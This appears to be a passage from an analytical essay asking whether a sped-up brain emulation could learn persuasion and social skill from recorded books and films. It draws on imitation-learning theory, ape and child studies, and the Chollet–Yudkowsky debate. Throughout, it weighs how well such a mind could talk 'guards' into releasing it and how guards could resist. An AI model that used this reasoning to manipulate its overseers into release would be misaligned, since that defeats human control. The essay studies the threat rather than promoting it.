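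The proof is about whole conversations. The learner and the expert are in the same situation until the first point where they would say different things, so the chance of getting through a conversation without such a difference is the same whichever of them is speaking. A learner that would match the expert throughout nearly all the filmed conversations will therefore also do so in nearly all of its own.

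With n recorded conversations and N candidate strategies, the learner falls short of the expert by at most 8R·ln(2N/δ)/n, where R is the most that one conversation can be worth and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The number of turns doesn't appear in this bound. If a conversation is worth 1 when it ends in a sale and 0 otherwise, there are a million candidate strategies, and δ is 5%, then about 14,000 recordings bring the learner within one percentage point of the expert's success rate, whether each conversation has 20 turns or 200. If every turn counts separately, R and therefore the bound grow with the number of turns, but only in proportion. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, letting the learner query the expert cannot improve on this in general.

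It would be unusual to have fourteen thousand recordings of one person selling consistently, and people don't say the same thing every time. When the expert varies and every turn matters to the result, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the conversation's length. Foster and colleagues found that learners who can query the expert face the same lower bound, so this is not an argument for live practice. If no single choice makes much difference to the final result, the number needed grows only linearly.

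The condition about strategies is more troublesome. An emulation of a shy engineer may be unable to reproduce a preacher's timing however often it watches him, so we can't assume that one human brain can learn whatever another does. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied learners that can get close to the expert but never match him. When such a learner is trained to predict each next step, its errors can grow with the length of the sequence, even though it could have followed a better strategy.

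According to Rohatgi and colleagues, the recordings contain enough information to avoid this growth in errors, but the method for extracting it is impractical. For one simple family of models, they prove under a standard assumption from cryptography that no efficient method can remove the growth. In a restricted case, more computing can reduce the errors, and a mind with subjective centuries might gladly accept that trade. Experiments fit this account. When Foster and colleagues made learners as capable as their experts, errors didn't grow with length in a walking task or an Atari game. They did grow in a task about closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complicated strategy. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), where the learner couldn't represent the expert's strategy, errors grew strongly with length under pure imitation and less under DAgger. A long relationship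 seems more like the bracket task than the walking task, because one has to remember who has been told what.

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions newer work in which recordings don't give learners of this limited kind enough information, even for a single-step task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the encouraging results are for discrete choices, such as words, and don't suit continuous control. It cites a proof that errors in continuous control can compound exponentially whatever the learning procedure. The theory is therefore more encouraging for an emulation that types than for one that has to control its pitch and the timing of its smile, although nobody has shown that conversation is as unstable as the control problems in these proofs.

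None of these guarantees goes beyond matching the expert. A learner could surpass the people in the films by acting as they do but without their slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, asked how much data this takes when the expert acts randomly with a fixed probability at each step. From recordings alone, the amount grows exponentially with length. With a slip rate of 10%, the relevant factor is about 10 for 20 turns and about 46,000 for 100 turns. Such an expert gets through 20 turns without a slip 12% of the time, but through 100 turns only about once in 38,000 attempts, so a library would hold hardly any flawless long conversations. If the learner can ask the same fallible expert what he would do in situations the learner itself reaches, the amount grows only polynomially.

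Their learner never finds out how a conversation ended. An adult emulation would see the customer leave and would wince at the same remarks as anyone else, so it could reject many mistakes by itself. The exponential difficulty is more likely to apply to faults too subtle for viewers to notice, which may be most of the faults that the best human persuaders still have.

### Recordings of people who intervene

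Pearl has argued that a system that only fits observed data stays on the lowest level of his causal hierarchy, whatever it optimises. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passively received data need not be observational. Someone who only reads about an experiment still learns its experimental results, and books and videos contain many records of people trying things and others responding.

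But every pitch in the 200 films was an intervention by a salesman, and the totals were still misleading. How well a film shows a pitch's effect depends on why the salesman chose it. If he was following a script from head office, or said the wrong line by mistake, his choice had nothing to do with the customer's mood, and the film is nearly as good as an experiment. Call-centre recordings might contain many such accidental experiments, and an emulation with years to spare could search for them.

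Published randomised trials are better still. If a coin decides which pitch each customer hears, about half of each group will be warm, and the results will be 35% for flattery and 45% for the plain pitch even if nobody can see the customers' moods. The emulation can read that result in a minute, but trials compare only a few messages at a time. A conversation with ten turns and three options at each has 59,049 possible sequences, and testing them all at 700 customers apiece would take about 40 million customers. The emulation would therefore have to work out what to say on the eighth turn from general principles that trials had tested separately.

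Lampinen and colleagues also showed that a learner can pick up a method of experimenting by watching others experiment. They built small systems of five linked variables, A to E, with new links in every episode. An expert changed each variable in turn, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. A neural network learned to imitate the expert from records alone. In those records, changing D never affected E.

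The researchers then gave the network live systems in which D strongly influenced E. It tried each variable, found the new link and used it, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's strategy than to simple rules based on correlation. In a version with ten variables, where a cue showed which five mattered, it also ran the right experiments on combinations it had never seen tested. It had to run these experiments itself, since observing the new system was not enough.

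This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that the emulation could learn from a library how to sound out a guard it had never met. However, the network had five tries without penalty, and its tests didn't change how the system worked. A guard who notices that someone is testing him may become more suspicious, which would change the behavior being tested. Lampinen and colleagues also caution that their systems were small, with few possible experiments, and that active learning is often more effective than passive learning.

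Explanations mattered a great deal in the harder tasks given to neural networks. In one, the rewarding object was unusual in colour, shape and texture all at once, so the data couldn't show which feature determined the reward. Networks that also learned to predict explanations later chose by whichever feature the explanations mentioned, such as shape or texture. A language model with 70 billion parameters could extend an experimenting strategy to a new feature after four worked examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Memoirs and textbooks could help the emulation in the same way by naming the cause that videos leave uncertain, but they could just as easily name the wrong one. For example, a salesman might wrongly credit his success to flattery, and a reader who believed him would learn to flatter.

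### What is missing and what is scarce

A larger or better library could fill many of the gaps. Long conversations without a slip are rare, but more recording would capture more of them. More footage could also show experts recovering from a bad start, persuaders who failed and never wrote a memoir, and customers' feelings about their purchases a year later. Better camera angles would show some of the moods that existing recordings miss.

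If recordings contain no trace of why people made a choice, and no trial has tested that choice, more footage of the same kind can't reveal its effect. The recordings also don't include people responding to this particular emulation. People might distrust a remark from software that they would accept from a colleague, or find the emulation's voice slightly creepy when it thinks it sounds warm. Films of similar speakers would narrow the possibilities, but the emulation's own mistakes may lead to conversations that none of those speakers had.

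Live practice can't teach some things either. Nobody can hear a first pitch twice, so a salesman with thirty years' experience still doesn't know whether the customer who walked out would have stayed for a different pitch. If a trial found that a plain pitch won 45% of customers and flattery won 35%, the plain pitch might win ten extra customers in every hundred and lose none, or it might win 45 whom flattery would have lost and lose 35 whom flattery would have won.

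Practice could fill the other gaps, but only at human speed. An emulation that couldn't see moods would need to try each of the two pitches on roughly 370 customers to have an 80% chance of detecting that the plain one was better. At ten minutes per customer, that is about 124 hours of conversation, or 14 subjective years at a speed-up of 1,000. Several copies could split the conversations and finish sooner, but they would still have to practise on about 740 people.

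## Evidence from evolution and culture

Evolution partly prepares newborns to deal with other people, and they learn the rest from those around them over the next twenty years or so. An emulation of an adult has the benefit of both, but an emulation of an infant would have to get from books and videos everything that children normally learn from other people.

How much the emulation would be missing depends on how much of human social skill comes from evolution and how much from culture. Researchers disagree about that, partly because nearly every human they can test has been shaped by both.

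### What large brains are for

According to the social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains because they live in complicated groups and have many relationships to manage. *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On* describes the core evidence as a simple statistical relationship between a species' usual social group size and its brain size, and humans fit the pattern. Dunbar (2024), in *The social brain hypothesis*, calls the relationship extremely robust and attributes it to selection for the specialised thinking that group life requires.

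This kind of correlation can't show which abilities the extra brain tissue provides. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis suggests that they are strategic. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (Baimel, Juda and colleagues, 2021) tests a version in which the most successful individuals could track what others knew and wanted, and used this to deceive rivals and keep allies. Their rivals then gained by reasoning one step further, so each improvement created pressure for another. If this is right, a talent for manipulation is a large part of what a human brain inherits, and even an infant emulation would have it in some undeveloped form.

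Social skill is less special under other hypotheses. *The lemur baseline* describes one in which larger brains evolved because they allowed faster learning and bigger memories, and another in which they evolved because they helped animals find food. If people learn about each other with the same general ability that they use for everything else, an emulation whose main advantage is study time has better prospects. If they rely on specialised abilities that develop only through contact with others, studying alone may not be enough.

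### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared these possibilities in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and understanding tools. The social tasks involved copying a solution that somebody had demonstrated, communicating about where a reward was, following a person's gaze, and working out what someone was trying and failing to do.

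| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social: copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Social: communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Social: gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children only matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, and in one of these, using a stick to reach a reward, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23% of the children did. If humans had simply evolved better general learning, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with each other. They also mention that humans may be good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children did better than the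 apes at some tasks about unseen physical causes.

About two-thirds of the social gap comes from copying, which the researchers tested with only three trials per participant. Without copying, the children average about 68% on the other two social scales and the chimpanzees 48%, so the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the social tasks put the apes at a disadvantage. The experimenter was human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also had a parent beside them and heard verbal instructions. In a reply printed with the letter, Herrmann's team answered that these last two differences would have affected the physical tasks as well, and that the children had in fact been shyer with the experimenters than the apes were. The one study that had compared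 human and ape demonstrators directly had found no difference. They added that apes do learn from others, but often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, so the 10% probably measures inclination as well as ability.

Results from other animals also suggest some caution about the tests. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on them as the apes. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that four parrot species often performed at chance level on an adapted version, yet did about as well as chimpanzees on its social tasks. We may therefore learn little about an animal's social life from a low score on these tasks.

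The bigger difficulty for the infant emulation is the children's age. They had lived among people for two and a half years and had been talking for about one, so we can't tell from the study how much of their lead was present at birth. *The use of individual, social, and animated cue information by capuchin monkeys* found that children and capuchins who had mastered a simple touchscreen task used social information in much the same way. This suggests that children's usual advantage may come from paying more attention to other people, possibly because of how they grew up.

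Orangutans provide some evidence of an inherited difference. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. They tested zoo animals so that both species had similar surroundings, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that species with more chances to learn from others also evolve to learn better on their own. If the same happened in humans, whose ancestors learned from each other far more than orangutans do, both emulations would inherit a brain unusually good at solitary study.

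### Skills that come from other people

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who worked on the comparison of children and apes, thinks children's early social skills matter because children use them to learn what earlier generations worked out. In his view, this learning accounts for most of the difference between a human adult and an ape. Herrmann and colleagues even say that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. Children may be well suited to cultural learning because they copy so closely, and someone who copies the actions in a technique can pass it on without knowing why it works. Tomasello (2018) recalls that his early studies of tool use seemed to show that chimpanzees reproduced a result while children reproduced the actions that led to it, though later research made him soften the contrast.

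Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard and one of Baimel's co-authors, makes a related argument about how the human brain became so large. Once people could learn reliably from each other, useful knowledge began to accumulate, and those who were better at acquiring it did better. Their skill at learning let more knowledge accumulate, which made learning even more valuable. This knowledge includes how to find food and make tools, but also how to choose allies and get one's way. On this view, people developed mind-reading mainly to learn from others and later used it to outwit them.

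Baimel and colleagues tested this on 280 children in Vancouver aged between three and seven. In their game, one player divides four stickers between two baskets and the other player chooses a basket. The best split is two and two if the chooser always wants more stickers, but three and one if he is nice and always takes the smaller share. Each child watched two adults play three rounds, then took over from the adult dividing the stickers and played four rounds against the same chooser. The children could have used what they had seen to exploit the chooser, but they kept copying the adult, which sometimes left them with fewer stickers.

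The adult also did some pointless things first, such as tapping each sticker twice and shuffling them around. Children who were better at reading minds copied fewer of these actions, but they were no better at exploiting the chooser. This supports Henrich's view, although we can't learn much from a sticker game with seven-year-olds about how adults use mind-reading in a negotiation. The difference in copying also shows why a learner might need some social skill before it can learn more from a film. An adult emulation watching a great negotiator would have some idea which of his habits matter, while an infant emulation might copy irrelevant ones, such as straightening his tie.

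The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and argues that mind-reading is culturally learned, much as reading print is. If she is right, the infant emulation would lack the ability it needs to learn from people. Novels might help it gain that ability, since they describe at length what their characters believe and want, but the infant would have to understand language first. If mind-reading is mostly inherited, as Herrmann and colleagues' conclusion suggests, the infant starts with more of the ability. The adult emulation has it in either case, so the dispute matters much less for the adult.

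### How much of the inheritance is on record

Herrmann and colleagues mention three ways people acquire their culture. Children learn their native language by interacting with others, learn the skills of making a living by working alongside experts, and in many societies learn writing and mathematics at school. Only schooling depends much on written records, and it usually includes a teacher who, unlike a book, can notice what a pupil has misunderstood and adjust the explanation.

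Books preserve what people have put into words, and films also preserve tacit knowledge, the things people do but can't explain, such as how long a good interviewer waits after an awkward answer. But most of what a family knows about handling its difficult members has never been written down or filmed, and people the emulation will never meet can't correct its mistakes.

In other respects, a library could cover far more than any upbringing. A person grows up in one or two families, attends a few schools and might have ten employers. The emulation could study thousands of families and offices, in many countries and over several centuries. This breadth may greatly help an adult emulation, because it already knows from its own life what taking part in social life is like and can use that to fill in what the records leave out.

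### Reading about a group and talking with it

The sociologist Harry Collins studies how outsiders become fluent in a group's way of talking. For 45 years, he followed the physicists who search for gravitational waves. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he mentions that he has twice passed convincingly as one of them in imitation games, where a person from one group answers questions as if he belonged to another. He calls this ability interactional expertise, which requires command of a field's language but not the ability to do its practical work.

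This is encouraging for an emulation because it suggests that someone can become fluent without physically doing the work. However, Collins believes that people acquire such fluency only by taking part in a community's conversations, above all the spoken ones. Reading can provide the information that a group has published, but not its members' unspoken understanding of which rules they may break or which published papers everybody ignores.

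Collins succeeded in an imitation game after decades of conversations with physicists, so his success doesn't show how someone would do who had read all their papers and watched films of their meetings but had never spoken to them. We would learn more from testing such a person. Films of meetings include spoken conversation, so a viewer might learn some of what Collins learned by talking.

Collins makes a different argument about the internet, based on stages of socialisation. Children learn spoken language and moral concepts from their family, then written language at school, then the language of a profession through higher education or an apprenticeship. A language model trained on the internet starts most of the way through the school stage. Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and gets the internet instead of a family. He thinks it would form no stable picture of the world,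 because a family gives a child one consistent account while the internet offers every possible opinion. He speculates that children first grasp what truth is when their parents call the same object by the same name every time.

But this is a problem with unselected reading, and the engineers in the thought experiment can choose what goes into the library. They could give an infant emulation several thousand hours of film of one sensible family, in which a ball is always a ball, and hold back the arguments until later. Whether a baby could learn to speak from such films is a separate question, better addressed by the evidence on childhood. Collins doesn't rule out socialising software. He accepts that language models have learned to write fluent English from text, and that machines able to understand speech and recognise objects might one day get the equivalent of a family upbringing.

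An emulation of an adult has already been socialized by family and school, so Collins's objection applies only to groups the scanned person never belonged to. An emulated schoolteacher who had read everything about computer security might still give herself away to a guard who worked in the field. She wouldn't necessarily need to pass as a colleague, though, since salesmen persuade dentists without pretending to be dentists.

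### Acculturation and the halting problem

Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) argue more generally, in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, that no machine could pass a long Turing test without a considerable period of acculturation, by which they mean learning in a social setting. In a Turing test, a judge talks to a machine and tries to tell whether it is human. People draw on a huge body of shared knowledge when they talk, which they accumulate as they grow up in a culture, and nobody could design all of it into a machine in advance.

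Edmonds and Gershenson also offer a proof that learning is different from computation. It uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. Edmonds and Gershenson consider a table that covers the first *n* programs in a numbered list, each with *n* possible inputs. With *n* = 100, the table has 10,000 entries, each a 1 if the program stops on that input and a 0 if it doesn't. A correct table exists for every *n*, but no single program can, for every *n*, produce the correct table and then stop, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

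A learner can still arrive at the correct table. It fills the table with 0s and runs every program for one step, then two steps, then three, and so on without end. Whenever a program stops, the learner changes that entry to a 1. Any program that stops does so after a finite number of steps, so at some point every entry is right, though the learner never knows that it has reached that point.

The proof doesn't settle whether a machine needs acculturation. Its learner is an ordinary program that any computer with enough memory could run. It succeeds where the other programs fail because it never has to stop and mark the table as finished. Edmonds and Gershenson acknowledge this difference and consider it crucial, since they define a computation as something that halts. But an emulation wouldn't have to halt either, and would keep running and changing as the learner does. The proof also doesn't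 involve society. Its learner finds out about programs by running them, and nothing in the mathematics favours conversation over books.

The claim about acculturation could still be true without the proof, but it mostly wouldn't apply to an adult emulation, because the person scanned was already acculturated. Edmonds and Gershenson similarly allow that one could "compile" the results of cultural learning into a machine. They think such a machine might pass a short test but would fail a long one, because it would have stopped learning. They compare it to a patient who keeps his old memories but can't form new ones, and who seems normal for the first part of a conversation. A working emulation would keep learning, though one with faulty learning rules might be much like the patient.

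### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the environment

François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that a mind's environment limits its intelligence as much as its brain does. He wrote that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape", and cited children who had grown up without human care. He compared improving a brain without changing its environment to trying to increase a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt. This comparison fits the sped-up emulation almost exactly.

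Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He agrees that a mind needs some experience to get from general ability to a particular skill, but denies that it needs a lot. One of his examples is a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. A predictor that doesn't know this at the start can use Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. If nine of the first twelve tosses are heads, the rule gives 10/14, or about 71%, which is already close to the true figure. Unlike a coin, however, a guard may act differently depending on what the emulation has said to him.

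Yudkowsky argues that we can't infer from neglected children that a mind must have an upbringing. He compares upbringing to light. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly without visual input, but the eyes don't necessarily supply most of the information needed to build it. Children have always grown up with light and among people, so evolution had no reason to make a brain that could manage without either. He says an engineer might design a mind that didn't need an upbringing.

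That seems right about designed minds, but it makes things worse for the infant emulation. If the newborn brain evolved to develop with people around, an exact copy of it needs them too. Running the copy 1,000 times faster doesn't remove that need, and may leave it waiting for people throughout its childhood.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is the game of Go. Human players learn from stronger players and from centuries of recorded games. AlphaGo also started from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky sees no reason why reasoning or science should be different, and says that civilisation also taught itself by a kind of self-play. But AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing itself, and an emulation limited to books and videos would have no such practice. Civilisation's social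 skills also came from practice, as people dealt with each other over thousands of years.

Elsewhere in the reply he imagines AI researchers running 1,000 times faster, with computers to work on but no new physics or biology experiments, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster rather than 1,000. He thus accepts that their surroundings would cancel most of the speed-up. These researchers could run their programs and see whether they worked. The emulation has nothing to try its ideas on, so it would presumably lose more of the speed-up, although even a small fraction of 1,000 times may be a lot. Chollet shows that speed can't replace every input, but not that an adult who has had a normal upbringing would run out of useful things to learn.

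### Persuaders and the people who resist them

The Machiavellian hypothesis describes an arms race in which people got better at both manipulating others and resisting manipulation. Human ancestors who gained by persuading others also lived among people who were trying to persuade them. If listeners had believed whatever they heard, liars would have exploited them until listening was no longer worthwhile. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues call the defences that people evolved "epistemic vigilance". We consider who is speaking, what they stand to gain, and whether their claims fit what we already believe. Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, argues that people are on the whole stubborn rather than gullible and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail.

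People's evolved defences against persuasion don't imply a ceiling near the level of the best humans, because those defences only had to work against other people. Similarly, a gazelle's speed protects it from cheetahs but is not much use against a rifle. AI systems in the study Clark summarised have already out-persuaded human experts in text.

Vigilance does imply a different limit, which depends on how common liars are. Suppose a listener gains 1 point on average by agreeing to an honest stranger's request, loses 5 by agreeing to a dishonest stranger's, and can't tell the two apart. If nine strangers in ten are honest, he gains an average of 0.4 points per request by agreeing to everything. If only three in four are honest, he loses half a point per request and does better to refuse everyone. A perfect liar therefore succeeds while liars are rare but fails once listeners know they are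 common, and more skill would not help him because listeners are no longer judging what he says.

An emulation would be in the more favourable position at first contact. The people it met would have defences suited to human persuaders, and might be no more suspicious of it than of a plausible colleague. But guards who knew what they were guarding could decide in advance to refuse any request for release, however reasonable it sounded. They could also ask a friend before acting, which doesn't require them to be cleverer than the emulation. Some people would break such a rule, but the emulation would have to persuade them to break it as well as convince them that its request was reasonable.

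People also learn to resist persuasion, partly from the same books and films as the emulation. Once a popular paperback describes a sales trick, some customers recognise it, and it works less well than it did in the recordings. The emulation's library would be out of date, and the emulation would have to try the trick on somebody to find out how well it still works.

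## Evidence from childhood, isolation and the body

An infant emulation would have to learn its first language from videos, and research on childhood gives good reasons to doubt that it could. This research matters much less for an adult emulation, because most of the experiments concern abilities that nearly every adult already has.

### Live speakers and recordings

Young babies can hear the differences between the speech sounds of any language. Between 6 and 12 months, they get worse at telling apart sounds that their own language doesn't use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse this decline in American nine-month-olds by exposing them to Mandarin. Each baby had 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. One group sat on a blanket while Mandarin speakers read them picture books, played with toys, looked them in the eye and called them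 by name. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English. In a second experiment, one group watched DVDs of the same Mandarin speakers using the same materials, and another group heard only the sound.

The researchers played one Mandarin consonant repeatedly and taught the babies to turn their heads when it changed to a similar one, rewarding correct turns with a moving mechanical toy. A baby who couldn't hear the change would score about 50%. Babies who had attended live sessions with Mandarin speakers averaged 66%, and those who had heard only English averaged 57%. The DVD groups did no better than the English group, although they had heard about 50% more Mandarin than the babies in the live sessions.

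Only ten babies finished the live Mandarin sessions and took the test, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The live sessions and the DVDs also belonged to separate experiments, so babies weren't randomly assigned between them. The babies paid less attention to the videos than to live speakers (2.8 against 3.5 on a five-point scale), and might have learned if they had kept watching. But babies who got only the sound paid much less attention still (1.5) and did about as well on the test as those who saw the picture.

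Five hours is also a tiny amount of study for an emulation, which would get through it in 18 seconds at a speed-up of 1,000. Perhaps 5,000 hours of recordings would work where five failed. A closer test comes from some hearing children whose deaf parents tried to teach them spoken English through television. The attempt failed, according to *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning*. But these children watched ordinary television, and a careful engineer could choose much better teaching material.

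The babies may also have lacked a reason to learn. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes a later experiment in which babies learned more from foreign-language videos when another baby was with them. The other baby couldn't have taught them the language, and the researchers think company raised their arousal, which helped them learn. If a live speaker helps mostly in the same way, engineers might find another way to keep an infant emulation alert, but they would then be altering its brain as well as its speed.

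In *Skype me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language*, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2013) separated the effect of the screen from the effect of getting a response. They taught invented verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months, some in person and some over video chat. The rest watched a recording of the experimenter's video chat with another child, so she was just as friendly, but her questions and pauses suited that child.

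*Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* explains that the study used four verbs, such as "meeping" for a turning action. In the test, the toddlers saw two film clips side by side and heard "Where is meeping?", and the researchers noted which clip they looked at. The toddlers learned the verbs in person and over video chat, but not from the recording. According to SRCD's *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers’ Ability to Learn Language* (2013), a press release about the study, the toddlers who learned the verbs could also apply them when different people performed the actions.

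A larger study got a different result, so this evidence for contingent feedback may be weaker than it looks. In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) taught 176 toddlers a made-up name for an object. The speaker named the object while looking at it in a bucket, and another object stayed in plain view, so the toddlers had to follow her gaze to work out which one she meant. They later had four chances to pick the named object from a pair, so guessing would give an average score of 2.

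| How the speaker appeared | Average score at 24 months | Average score at 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responding to the child | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, following a script | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On live video, responding to the child | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On recorded video | 2.18 | 2.00 |

At 24 months, the toddlers did reliably better than chance only when the speaker was in the room and responding to them. At 30 months, they also learned from a speaker in the room who followed her script regardless of what they did. Neither age group reliably learned from video, even when the speaker could see them and used their names. However, each average comes from only 22 children. For the 30-month-olds on live video, the true average could plausibly be from about 1.9 to 3.2, so they may have learned nothing or as much as the children with a speaker in the room.

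Troseth and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including that Roseberry's toddlers had played with the experimenter over the video link before the lesson and heard each word 12 times instead of four. In an earlier experiment, two-year-olds played with a woman over live video for five minutes, then followed her directions to a hidden object about as well as if she had been in the room.

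Roseberry's toddlers also took the test on a screen, while Troseth's had to apply what they had seen on a screen to real objects. *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development* reports that 15-month-olds failed to transfer what they had learned from touchscreens to real objects, or from real objects to touchscreens. Some of the trouble with video may therefore come from changing medium. An emulation that studied films and then met people over video would not have to make that change.

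The evidence that contingent feedback matters is clearer for learning to produce sounds. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment in which nine-month-olds began to use the patterns of their mothers' speech when their mothers responded to their babbling. Other babies, who heard responses that were out of time with their babbling, did not. This fits the idea that recordings are better for learning to understand people than for learning what to say to them.

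In *Learning from video*, Strouse and Samson (2021) combined 122 results on children up to age six and found that the children learned less from video than from a person, by about half a standard deviation. If children taught by video scored at the 50th percentile, those taught in person would score at the 69th (Education Week, 2020). The gap was about half as large in children over three.

Children still learn something from video. EdCentral, a site that summarises education research, describes another meta-analysis in which television and video improved young children's vocabulary by about 0.2 standard deviations in experiments. An adult emulation would presumably have less trouble learning from video than a six-year-old, but we can't work out how much less from experiments on young children.

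### Learning from other people's conversations

In experiments by the psychologist Nameera Akhtar and colleagues, two-year-olds learned a new word by overhearing one adult use it with another. Troseth and colleagues cite later work in which toddlers also learned this way from conversations on video. This suggests filling the emulation's library with videos of people talking to each other, which at least show how one person responds to another, rather than videos of people speaking to the camera. But the toddlers had already spent two years with their families and could understand much of what they heard.

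By about age three, children also learn about social atmosphere from recordings. In *Positive Peer Groups Support Preschoolers' Word Learning*, Breitfeld, Snoberger and Saffran (2026) showed 44 children aged three to five animated videos of a classroom and then taught them new words. Children who had watched a positive group of classmates learned the words better.

Babies can learn some things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites an experiment in which babies of eight to ten months regained their sensitivity to differences between faces of another race after watching videos daily for three weeks. In another, one-year-olds regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD that played at home while their parents went about their day. An infant emulation might therefore learn from recordings to distinguish faces and rhythms, even if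 it couldn't learn speech that way.

The best evidence that recordings contain enough information to start learning a language comes from a neural network. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of footage from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1% of his waking life. They trained the network to tell which video frames went with which utterances. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

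The network learned without anyone responding to it, so a learner can get at least some word meanings from recordings alone. But the child who recorded the footage chose where to look and what to pick up, and the adults around him talked about things that had caught his attention. An infant emulation given the same footage might not learn from it as the network did, since the babies in Kuhl's experiment had good recordings and didn't learn even the sounds. Knowing when a friend is offended also requires much more than knowing which pictures show a ball.

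### Growing up without responsive adults

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours or less. To learn what years without normal company do to a child, researchers have had to study children who had already lived that way. Some of the best-known cases, such as the American girl Genie, also involved severe abuse, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from isolation.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project provides better evidence because it was a randomised trial. Its researchers recruited 136 young children, with an average age of 22 months, from six Romanian institutions. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how they drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to trained foster families and which would stay, so families could not pick the healthiest or friendliest children. The researchers also followed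 72 children who had never lived in an institution.

Foster care had social benefits many years later. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that, at age 12, children in the institutional group were 7.2 times more likely than those in the foster group to score above a cut-off for callous and unemotional traits. The groups did not differ significantly when the researchers compared the full range of scores, so the benefit may have been limited to the children with the most serious problems. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the foster group was also less irritable at 16.

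Among boys, foster care seems to have reduced callousness partly because caregivers responded to their distress. The caregivers' warmth did not explain the improvement. The evidence is only a statistical association within the trial, but it suggests that a kind face on a screen would not be enough for an infant emulation if nobody reacted when it was upset.

The trial probably understates the harm of institutional life, because the researchers let children in the institutional group move to families, and many later did. An infant emulation would be even more isolated than the children in the institutions, who had some contact with staff and each other. It would have far more films than they did, but nobody has tested how far films could make up for the lack of people.

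*Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, based on the same children at about age 12, links early deprivation to later social problems through poorer associative learning, which is learning which things go together. This is a particular problem for an infant emulation, because the thought experiment relies on a normal ability to learn as well as a huge amount of time, and an infant that grew up alone might also become a worse learner. It would then learn less from each film, and running it faster would not repair the damage.

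An adult emulation would also be alone for what felt like years. It might become lonely, get out of the habit of conversation or go mad. But the children's problems came from growing up without enough care, so we can't infer from them how isolation would affect someone whose social abilities had already developed.

### Language and other people's beliefs

To persuade people, it helps to know what they believe, including when they are wrong. Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand that someone can hold a false belief. In one story, a girl puts a toy in a box and leaves, and her brother moves it to a cupboard. The child being tested has to work out where the girl will look for it. Most children can do this by about age five.

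Deaf children with hearing parents often learn language several years late if nobody signs to them. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that these children are also late to understand false beliefs, even on tests that need hardly any words. The children's scores depended on their vocabulary and on how well they understood sentences such as "she thinks that the toy is in the box".

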